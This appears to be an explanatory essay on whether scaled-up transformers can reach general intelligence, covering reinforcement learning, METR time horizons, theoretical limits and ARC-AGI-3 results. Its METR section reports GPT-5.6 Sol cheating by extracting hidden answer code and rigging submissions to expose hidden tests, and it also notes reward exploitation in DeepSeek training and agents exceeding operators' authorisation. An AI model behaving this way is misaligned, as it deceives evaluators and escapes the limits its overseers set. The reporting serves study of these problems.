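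Developers already replace their models often. OpenAI went from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6 Astra in under nine months, with at least three versions in between. Developers can also train a general model further for a particular job, as AREX-2's developers did for web research. In both cases the developers decided what the model should learn. Neither is an example of a model that improved by doing its job for one employer. A company that serves millions of customers also couldn't put each one's preferences into one shared set of weights.

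The most ambitious reply is to let the weights change during use. In test-time training, the model takes small training steps on the text it is currently reading, so that some of the information ends up in its parameters. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, compare today's models to people with anterograde amnesia, who remember their distant past and the last few minutes but can't form new long-term memories. In a transformer, attention responds to every new token, while the feed-forward blocks, which hold much of its long-term knowledge, never change after training. The researchers, most of them at Google, want something in between:

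- Some blocks update often, so they adapt quickly but soon lose what they have learned.
- Others update rarely and keep knowledge for longer.
- When a fast block forgets something, the network can partly recover it from a slower one.

Their design, Hope, combines these blocks with a component that learns how to update itself. They tested it on learning a new language, adding new categories to ones it already knew, and answering questions about unfamiliar documents, and they call the results promising. These tests are proofs of concept and fall well short of months of paid work. In December 2025, Patel predicted that companies would release something they called continual learning in 2026, but thought matching people might take another 5 to 10 years. The memory features OpenAI described for Astra in September, notes and a searchable history, don't change its weights.

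It is unclear whether the scaling argument would survive if a design like Hope proved necessary. A transformer whose weights keep changing is still a transformer, and it can keep its attention layers when the blocks that update at different speeds replace its feed-forward blocks. Hope's self-modifying component departs further from the standard design. De Freitas's 2022 list, which included smarter memory, leaves room for such a design. Success with longer context windows, notes and retraining would support the stricter claim that no new paradigm is needed, while a need for Hope would support the people who expected one more discovery.

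## How does a text predictor become a system that pursues goals?

Notes and internet access give a model more information, but they don't explain why it would use that information to pursue a goal. By a definition researchers can test, a system pursues a goal if it chooses actions for their expected effect on an outcome and changes course when they fail. It doesn't need desires or awareness to do this. Researchers can test for it by blocking the obvious route to the outcome and seeing whether the system tries another.

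A base model meets this standard only in part. If a user asks it to repair a program, it writes what repairs usually look like, because it was trained to predict text and its code was never run during pretraining. Some of the training text records people pursuing goals, such as programmers who try a fix, see it fail and try something else, so the model can imitate the pattern. Engineers make the pattern more dependable with reinforcement learning, which makes successful actions more likely, and with an agent loop, which lets the model act and see the results.

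### Learning from scored attempts

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores each one, and training raises the probability of the better answers. The Chinese company DeepSeek uses a version that compares each answer with the others in its group:

A = (r − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

Here r is the answer's score and A is its advantage, which is positive if the answer beat the average. The training program then moves the parameters in the direction

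g = average of A × ∇ log p(answer | question)

where ∇ log p is the direction that raises the probability of that answer fastest. This is the policy gradient. "Policy" is the usual term for the probabilities a model gives to its possible actions.

Suppose a model has two ways of answering a question: a correct method, which it uses 20% of the time, and a wrong one. A single parameter θ sets the odds of the correct method at e^θ, so θ starts at −1.386. The model writes five answers, and one is right. The average score is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, which gives the right answer an advantage of 2 and each wrong one −0.5. Raising θ by a small amount changes log p by 0.8 times that amount for the correct method and by −0.2 times that amount for the wrong one:

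g = [2 × 0.8 + 4 × (−0.5) × (−0.2)] / 5 = 0.4

With a step size of 1, θ rises to −0.986 and the model uses the correct method 27% of the time. Another such step raises this to about 37%, still without anyone showing the model a solution.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) points out that if every answer in a group fails, the formula sets every advantage to zero and the model learns nothing from that question. If the model gets a question right 1% of the time, all the answers in a group of 16 will fail in 85% of cases. This kind of training therefore needs problems that the model already solves occasionally.

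### DeepSeek-R1

OpenAI's o1 showed in 2024 that reinforcement learning could improve a model's reasoning, but OpenAI published few details. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) was the first open account of such training on a large scale. DeepSeek trained a base model without giving it worked solutions. At each of 10,400 steps, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions. A program rewarded final answers that matched the known ones, code that passed tests, and answers in the right format.

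The resulting model, R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Its score rose to 86.7% when it answered each question 16 times and only its most common answer counted. Both results were above the human competitors' average.

R1-Zero's answers also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. The model began to check its steps, go back and try other approaches, and at one point it began using the word "wait" much more often. DeepSeek had rewarded only the result and the format, so these habits spread because they led to right answers. The model was correcting course in the operational sense, though it could act only on its own text. Its output was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the final R1, DeepSeek first trained the model on thousands of conversational examples. It also added a reward for keeping to one language,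 though this reward slightly lowered the model's scores.

### From answers to actions

The harnesses that let models use a browser or move a robot arm share a design called the agent loop. The model writes a command, receives the result and writes the next command, until it reports that the task is finished or its budget runs out.

A model asked to repair a program might run the tests, read the error message, change a line and run the tests again. If they still fail, the new error message becomes part of the input, so the model can use it to choose the next command. The model can correct its mistakes this way even though its weights are frozen.

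Reinforcement learning can also cover the whole loop. The probability of a sequence of actions is a product, so its logarithm is a sum:

log p(sequence) = log p(action 1 | goal) + log p(action 2 | goal, action 1, result 1) + …

The final score multiplies every term, so a pointless command in a successful attempt gets as much credit as the decisive one. The decisive command gets more credit only over many attempts, because it appears more often in the successful ones.

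### Returns to reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent over 400,000 GPU-hours measuring how the benefits grow with compute. They found an S-shaped curve:

P = P₀ + (P_max − P₀) / (1 + (C_half/C)ᵇ)

P is the share of test problems the model solves, P₀ is the share near the start, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and P_max is the ceiling. At C_half, the model has made half of its possible gain. If b is 2, close to a value from one of their comparisons, the model has made 80% of the gain at twice that compute and 94% at four times that compute. In their largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

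The ceiling depends on the model and the training recipe. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the best recipe had a ceiling of about 61% on mathematics problems. In an earlier version of the recipe, more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer had raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Longer answers also raised it. A larger mixture-of-experts model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller model using a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This supports the scaling argument, since a plateau at one size can be a reason to train a bigger network.

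However, the test problems came from the same collection as the training problems. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with other subjects. Its curves predicted mathematics scores well up to nearly twice the compute used for fitting, but were less reliable for programming and planning. The study also trained a Qwen model from Alibaba and a Gemma model from Google on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. A system that pursues goals in general would need gains that carry over to other tasks more reliably.

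### New abilities or old ones?

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether reinforcement learning only brings out what a base model could already do. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, they gave models many attempts at each problem and measured pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

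A base model might solve one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%. After training, it might solve the first in 90% of attempts and never solve the second. Its average score on a single attempt would rise from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts. Lucky guesses explain little of this difference. The researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 very hard problems it had answered correctly and found at least one sound solution to 24 of them. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present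 in the base models. However, they attributed this to current training methods and thought that longer training or practice with multi-step tasks might do better.

Later results are mixed. On a planning task called BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, Cheng and colleagues' mathematics training raised the success rate within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. They also sorted solutions by strategy and found that 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. This is limited evidence that training created new strategies, because a strategy the base model uses 2% of the time would be missing from 16 attempts in 72% of cases. Cheng and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model, that coverage can widen even when training only makes rare strategies more common.

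Cai and colleagues got larger gains by addressing the blind spot directly. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems near or just beyond the limit of what the model could solve in 256 attempts, trained it briefly on a teacher's solutions, and then used reinforcement learning. This raised the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. But the new strategies came from the teacher, which fits Yue and colleagues' finding that distillation can add abilities.

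Yue and colleagues seem to be right about much of this training, at least for the fairly small models that researchers outside the big companies can afford to study. Their finding is less serious for AGI than it looks, because an agent can't try 256 plans in the real world and keep the one that matches an answer key. On a long task it has to get nearly every step right the first time, and this training makes that more likely. But the finding does mean that reinforcement learning depends on what pretraining has already put into the network.

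### How much one verdict can teach

Toby Ord objects that reinforcement learning is inefficient. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, he estimates that models get 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less information from an hour of reinforcement learning than from an hour of pretraining. A model that writes a 10,000-token answer and is told only whether it was right or wrong gets at most one bit of information. In pretraining, the model learns from every token, so 10,000 tokens carry about 28,000 bits if the text leaves about 7 equally likely candidates for each one. An agent that writes a million tokens before it is graded gets a hundred times less information per token than the model that writes 10,000.

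During training, R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers. Each was marked right or wrong, so the marks carried at most 5.3 million bits of information, or two-thirds of a megabyte. That is far too little to teach someone mathematics, yet the AIME score rose fivefold. As Yue and colleagues argue, the network probably already had the mathematical ability, and the marks only had to select the habits that worked. Much of the information in ordinary text, by contrast, concerns the exact choice of words. Reinforcement learning may therefore need little training where the base model already has the ability, and an extremely large amount where it doesn't.

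Ord also finds, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, that OpenAI's reasoning models typically need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from using 100 times as much compute when they answer. Developers could make large increases in the past because they started from so little. According to Khatri and colleagues, R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took only 3.75% as much compute as its pretraining, so it could grow about 27-fold before the two were equal. OpenAI increased its own reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and its successor, o3.

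Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the data behind these comparisons are thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls fast. The argument from information also has a gap. If each bit always takes 10,000 times as much compute, training needs more compute throughout, but progress need not slow down as compute grows. It would slow down if scores became rarer, which happens when tasks get longer and are still scored only at the end. Developers can reduce this problem by scoring intermediate steps, provided that someone can tell which ones are good.

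### Do small errors add up?

Yann LeCun argues that a system which produces its output one piece at a time will go wrong on long tasks, because each piece could contain an error. If each piece has a 1% chance of error and one error ruins the task, the chance of getting through 100 pieces is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

The arithmetic is right if no mistake is ever repaired. If the model notices and fixes nine errors in ten, the risk of a lasting error is 0.1% a step, and the chance of success is 90% over 100 steps and 37% over 1,000. Repair therefore lets the model handle tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success, and an agent loop gives it regular chances to make repairs. This doesn't help with mistakes that produce no visible sign, such as a misread instruction.

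METR has collected the best-known data on long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced its measure, the time horizon. The researchers proceed as follows:

1. They pay skilled people to do a set of tasks and record how long the successful ones take.
2. They run each model on the same tasks, around eight times each, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes.
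3. They fit a curve that predicts the model's success rate from the logarithm of the human time.
4. They read off the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. The model itself may need far less time, or more. The table combines the figures that METR (2026) published in January with later ones that Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took from METR's data file in October:

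| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3 to 13.6 hours |
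| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

If each step had the same chance of an error and errors were never corrected, these numbers could have grown so quickly only if that chance had fallen sharply. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth mainly to greater reliability and ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use.

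The horizons at 80% success test LeCun's formula more directly. If the error rate is fixed and errors are never repaired, a model that succeeds half the time at 12 hours should succeed 80% of the time at 3.9 hours. Claude Opus 4.6's measured horizon at 80% is only 70 minutes. The margins of error are wide, but Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 show the same pattern. The models fail more often on short tasks than the formula predicts, and their success falls more slowly as tasks get longer. Success evidently depends a good deal on the kind of task, not only on its length. For an employer, the 80% figure is more sobering, since one attempt in five fails even at 70 minutes.

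### What METR's tasks can and can't measure

All the tasks behind these figures involve software or research, which METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) calls an important limitation. The January version has 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the time for the rest. The choice of tasks also affects the figures. When METR changed part of the set in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%.

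GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR (2026) tested in June, exposed a different problem. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer, and in others it submitted work that was rigged to reveal the hidden tests. The result depends almost entirely on how the researchers count these attempts:

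| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

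This cheating is goal-directed behaviour under the operational definition. The goal was a high score, which the task's author had meant only as a sign that the work was done. Reinforcement learning can encourage such cheating because it strengthens whatever behaviour earned the reward. For questions without a checkable answer, DeepSeek based the reward on a second network's predictions of which responses people would prefer. It used this reward only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps because the model learned to exploit it.

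### Work that no program can check

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20 with a new set of tasks, including much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relies on reporting by The Information.

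The results were much weaker where success depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two such tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

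Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, doubts that the long horizons carry over even to ordinary research work. In data on how OpenAI's staff use AI in their jobs, the tasks that models could handle at 80% success were far shorter than extrapolations of METR's chart predict, and their length grew much more slowly from June to October. The two measures aren't strictly comparable, since a colleague's request may be vague or depend on unwritten context, while a benchmark task has to be complete and gradable. But vague requests are a normal part of most jobs, so the lower figures are probably the better guide to what an agent can do in those jobs without help.

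Persistence doesn't make up for this weakness. In 2026, some agents pursued tasks beyond what their operators had authorised. This is evidence that they could keep working towards an outcome, but not that they could judge well what to do.

Supporters of scaling can answer that judgement also has consequences, which developers could use as a reward. But the results of choosing a research direction may take months to appear and may depend as much on luck as on the choice. The model would then have to learn judgement from very few, very noisy rewards, unless pretraining has already given it good judgement that reinforcement learning only needs to bring out.

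## Are there problems a transformer cannot solve at any size?

Poor judgement in today's models has three possible explanations. A transformer may be unable to carry out the necessary computation, whatever its weights. Suitable weights may exist, but training on examples may fail to find them. Or developers may not have trained a good enough model yet. People on both sides of the scaling debate often treat these explanations as one, though each needs different evidence and only the first would be a permanent limit.

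### What a single pass can compute

A transformer that answers without writing out intermediate steps sends its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer handles all the tokens in parallel, but the number of layers limits how many steps the network can do one after another.

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that such a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit can solve if it may get wider, but not deeper, as the input grows. Each gate in the circuit checks whether at least a set number of its inputs are 1. The proof assumes realistic numerical precision, and *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extended the result to precision far beyond anything practical.

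A transformer can still solve many long problems. For example, if each of a thousand people may have flipped a light switch, it can work out whether the light is on by counting the flips. It can count them in parallel because their order doesn't matter.

Order does matter in an example from Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, which asks where a ball ends up after a series of swaps. Suppose five cups hold balls 1 to 5 in order, and someone swaps the contents of cups 1 and 3, then 3 and 5, then 4 and 2:

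12345 → 32145 → 32541 → 34521

Ball 5 ends up in cup 3. If the first two swaps trade places, it ends up in cup 1.

A network can do part of this work in parallel by merging neighbouring swaps. A thousand swaps become 500 combined moves, then 250, until one is left after ten rounds. A million swaps take 20 rounds. Every doubling of the list adds a round, so a network with a fixed number of layers eventually has too few layers for the list. Nobody knows a shortcut, and most theorists believe there is none, but this is unproven. Kolaitis and Sengupta note in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) that nobody has even ruled out that TC⁰ contains every problem a computer can solve in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input length.

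Tracking swaps matters because many other tasks contain the same problem. According to *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025), tracking five or more objects is as hard as any task of this kind. Merrill and colleagues show that following a chess game can be equally hard if the record gives only the squares each piece moves from and to. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) proves the same for following shuffled objects through a video.

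In experiments by Merrill and colleagues, transformers with a fixed number of layers did not learn to track such rearrangements. A simple recurrent network, which reads in sequence like an LSTM, learned to do so with a single layer. S4, the alternative to attention that de Freitas mentioned in 2022, also failed and has the same theoretical limit as the transformer. Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that any network as parallel as the transformer has this weakness. Parallel processing makes training on huge amounts of text affordable.

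But the proof applies to transformers of fixed depth that must answer perfectly on sufficiently long inputs. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) shows that a transformer can track a list of swaps of any length if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input length. If each round of merging took four layers, 80 layers would be enough for a million swaps. Any given network will still fail on some long enough list, but a deeper network could handle that list.

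### What written steps add

The proof from 2022 also doesn't cover a model that reads its own output, as reasoning models do. Such a model can write down the order of the balls after each swap, so its next step needs only the last line and the next swap. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) explains that writing T steps raises the number of operations a transformer can do in sequence from its depth to T.

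Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the gain depends on the number of steps:

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | Steps if n is 1,000 | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Problems in TC⁰, such as the light switch |
| About log n | About 10 | Little or nothing more |
| About n | About 1,000 | Swaps, and any other task that needs only a fixed number of internal states |
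| About n² | About 1 million | Whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets |
| Any fixed power of n | Depends on the power | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The positive results assume an idealised form of attention and a slight change to how the network rescales its vectors. They also show only that suitable weights exist. Merrill and Sabharwal say that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps probably takes too much computation to be practical. If the number of steps is the square of the input length, an input of a million tokens takes a trillion steps.

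According to a newer result in Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, ordinary attention is enough to imitate any computer program if the number of steps is unlimited. Engineers can also add sequential steps without having the model write them out, by running the same layers repeatedly. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), these looped transformers can match written steps using one repetition for each step. So the theory gives no reason to think that other computers can compute anything a transformer with enough room to work can't.

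### Learning the method or the pattern

Even if suitable weights exist, training may settle on something simpler. In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested this with three tasks that combine many small steps: multiplying long numbers, solving logic puzzles about who lives in which house, and picking numbers from a list to get the highest sum without taking two adjacent numbers. Without special training, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit multiplications right.

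They then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It was nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes in its training data, but failed on larger ones. Training on fully worked solutions didn't fix this, nor did continuing for 60 passes over the data, which cost $50,000.

The researchers concluded that the models were matching pieces of familiar calculations. The last digit of 7 × 49, for example, depends only on 7 × 9, so a model can get it right without doing the whole multiplication. Such shortcuts explain why wrong answers often had correct first and last digits. The models tested predate the reasoning models of 2024, so the study is better evidence about the training methods used before then than about transformers in general.

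*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation for failures on longer problems. In its idealised model of training, with a fixed vocabulary and the usual ways of marking token positions, a transformer can learn from short examples to solve much longer ones reliably only if the problem is in TC⁰, even when the model writes out its steps. A transformer that writes out its steps can compute the result of a long list of swaps, but training on short lists doesn't guarantee that it learns a method that works for long ones.

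One obstacle is finding the latest of many similar notes. To find what cup 3 holds, a model may have to search through hundreds of old entries about that cup. Kraus and colleagues give each location its own label, which they call a signpost, and record every change as a move from an old value to a new one. The model can then work out what cup 3 holds by counting moves. Ball 5 is there if it has entered once more often than it has left. They prove that a transformer with an unlimited supply of labels can learn to imitate any program at any length.

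In experiments, transformers trained from scratch failed on longer versions of three tasks, including rearranging objects, and the new format for writing out their working helped. It also improved the answers of existing models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. This favours the scaling argument, because changing how a model writes its working is a much smaller step than a new paradigm.

### Apple's puzzles

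Apple researchers carried the question over to reasoning models in June 2025. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make gradually harder:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one.
- Checker Jumping: make two rows of checkers change places.
- River Crossing: ferry pairs of people across a river under rules about who may be together.
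- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks.

The researchers tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, among others, and compared some of them with versions that don't reason before answering. On easy puzzles, the ordinary versions did as well or better and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models led on puzzles of medium difficulty. Beyond a certain difficulty, every model's accuracy fell to zero. Shortly before that point, the reasoning models began to write less, although they were well below their output limit. Giving them the correct method didn't prevent the collapse.

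*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose author credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, replied that the study had mistaken a limit on output length for a limit on reasoning. Solving a tower of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. If each move takes ten tokens, a model can write out the solution for 12 disks (4,095 moves) within the 64,000-token limit, but not for 13 (8,191). Some of the River Crossing puzzles also had no solution, so a model that correctly gave up was marked as failing. In a preliminary test, models could write a program that solves the tower puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves.

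The objection about impossible puzzles is decisive for those puzzles. The output limit explains less, because the models cut their reasoning short well before reaching it, though the *Comment* suggests that they anticipated running out of space. Writing a program shows that a model knows the method, but Apple tested whether it could carry out the method by itself. Small errors also add up, as in LeCun's argument. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would finish the ten-disk puzzle, which takes 1,023 moves, only 36% of the time. The version with tools is more relevant to judging whether a system could do a job, since a person would use a computer too.

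*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) repeated two of the puzzles with models that worked step by step or talked to each other in pairs. The pairs kept working even on puzzles that had no solution. Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the full Apple study with models from 2026, so it is unknown how far the point of collapse has moved. The best recent evidence on unfamiliar puzzles comes from the ARC-AGI tests.

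### Chollet's distinction between skill and learning

François Chollet, who designed these tests, argued in 2019 that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence. A program can become superhuman at Go through vast amounts of practice and still be no use at any other game. Chollet wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) accordingly defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a person can, and just as efficiently.

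In the first version, ARC-AGI-1, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns one grid into the other, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic notions such as objects, symmetry and counting. The winner of a 2020 contest got about 20% with a program that tried combinations of simple operations. Scaling up pretraining barely helped, and base models still did poorly in March 2026. The breakthrough came in late 2024 with OpenAI's reasoning models.

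ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, combines several rules in one puzzle. People need about 300 seconds per puzzle, compared with 30 for the first version. Leading models scored a few percent at first, and that year's contest winner scored 24%. OpenAI's figures show that GPT-6 Astra had reached 95.0% by September 2026.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells, without any instructions. The player has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Each completed level earns a score for efficiency:

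level score = (actions a typical person needed / actions the model needed)²

A model that needs ten times as many actions as a person on a level scores 1% on that level. Later levels count more, with weights of 1 to 5 in a game of five levels. Suppose a model finishes only the first three levels, matching people on the first and needing twice as many actions on the other two. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × ¼ + 3 × ¼) / 15, or 15%.

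| Model | Harness | Score on ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | Standard | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | Standard | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, July 2026 | Standard | 30.16% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

A model that matched people on only the easy first level of every game would score about 7%, and the early models scored far below that. Two models released after the test did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7.

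The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, by which it means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private games used for the scores in the table.

### Why the harness changes the score

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness held its models back by discarding their private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of the game passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. OpenAI changed the harness to keep the reasoning and to summarise old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens.

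The Provider Adapter harness gives Astra the same kind of help. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with this harness even with its reasoning setting off. That is far above its best score with the Standard harness, where it keeps only the notes it chooses to write, so memory made more difference than extra reasoning.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises the widely repeated comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, because the two models used different harnesses. With the Standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a very large increase for two months.

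Which score is fairer depends on the question. The Standard harness tests every company's model under the same conditions. But the other harness is closer to how people play, because people remember what they were thinking a moment ago. Its features are also general ones that OpenAI uses in its products.

In early tests, one harness built for the games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but left it at 0% on another. The foundation also published a harness that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. Strands Agents, which makes agent software, claims 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 with its own harness, but this is weak evidence because it doesn't make clear which games it used.

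Although ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, Astra with the Provider Adapter needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. By Chollet's measure, it learned these games faster than people do. But the run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while a human tester cost about $13 before bonuses.

ARC Prize nevertheless does not call Astra AGI. Unlike most real-world work, the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and a definite goal, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result.

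### Mathematics without a lasting barrier

AI scores rose almost as quickly on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI. When it launched in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). In September 2026, OpenAI reported 98% for Astra. QbitAI gives the score as 97.6%, or 42 of 43 problems, and adds that Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved before.

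The two scores come from different versions of the test. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* explains that Epoch AI published a corrected set in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Errors in the test may have caused some early failures, but they can't account for most of the rise from 5% to 98%. OpenAI also says that Astra has helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics, which a model can't do by reproducing published answers.

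### General ability or targeted training?

High scores can also come from practice on similar material. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that this happened with the first two versions of the test. A developer can have a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, check the answers with a program and train on the reasoning that succeeded. As evidence, the paper cites a run by Google's Gemini 3. The prompt didn't mention ARC-AGI or say which colour each number stood for, but the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, as the ARC puzzles do. It must have seen a lot of ARC material, though this doesn't show that Google was aiming at the test.

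ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for, because only 25 games are public and the private ones mostly work differently. A developer could still train on thousands of invented games, and outsiders can't check whether OpenAI did. Astra can control robots without further training by the experimenters, which is some evidence of broader ability, since practice on grid games would hardly explain it.

The foundation thinks reasoning models still need a base model that knows the subject and an exact way to check answers during training. It argues that human reasoning isn't tied to familiar subjects in this way. The weak results on designing evaluations and judging philosophical arguments fit this view, but the scores on ARC-AGI-3 count against it, unless training on similar games explains them.

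Testing existing models on the day a new kind of test appears is one way to separate general ability from preparation. In March 2026, models that had made rapid progress on ARC-AGI-2 scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. The harness partly explains the low scores, but even with OpenAI's better settings, the later and stronger Sol reached only 38.3% on the easier public games. Astra came out more than five months after the test, so its score doesn't show how it would have handled a format new to its developers. ARC Prize is now considering tests of open-ended innovation, whose first scores will be better evidence of generality than a score of 99.9% on the games.

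## Does learning from recorded data leave out something intelligence needs?

The right weights for a task may exist, but training still has to find them, and some critics think recorded text and video are the wrong data for that. Yann LeCun says a system must learn to predict the effects of its actions and use those predictions to plan. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, says it must learn from the results of its own actions. Some philosophers hold that understanding requires a body.

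### LeCun's case against predicting every detail

A text predictor can give every possible next token a probability, but a video has too many possible next frames to list. In his Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) argued that generative models don't work for images because they must predict every detail, including details the past doesn't determine.

If a pen balanced on its tip may fall left or right, a network that gives one best guess for each pixel will show a blurred pen falling both ways. LeCun raised this objection in a July talk, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026). The objection is weaker now that video generators start from noise and can produce one sharp future, much as a robot's action head does. But these generators still use computation on made-up details. LeCun said in the same talk that "the very idea of a generative model does not work in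 the real world", according to French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*.

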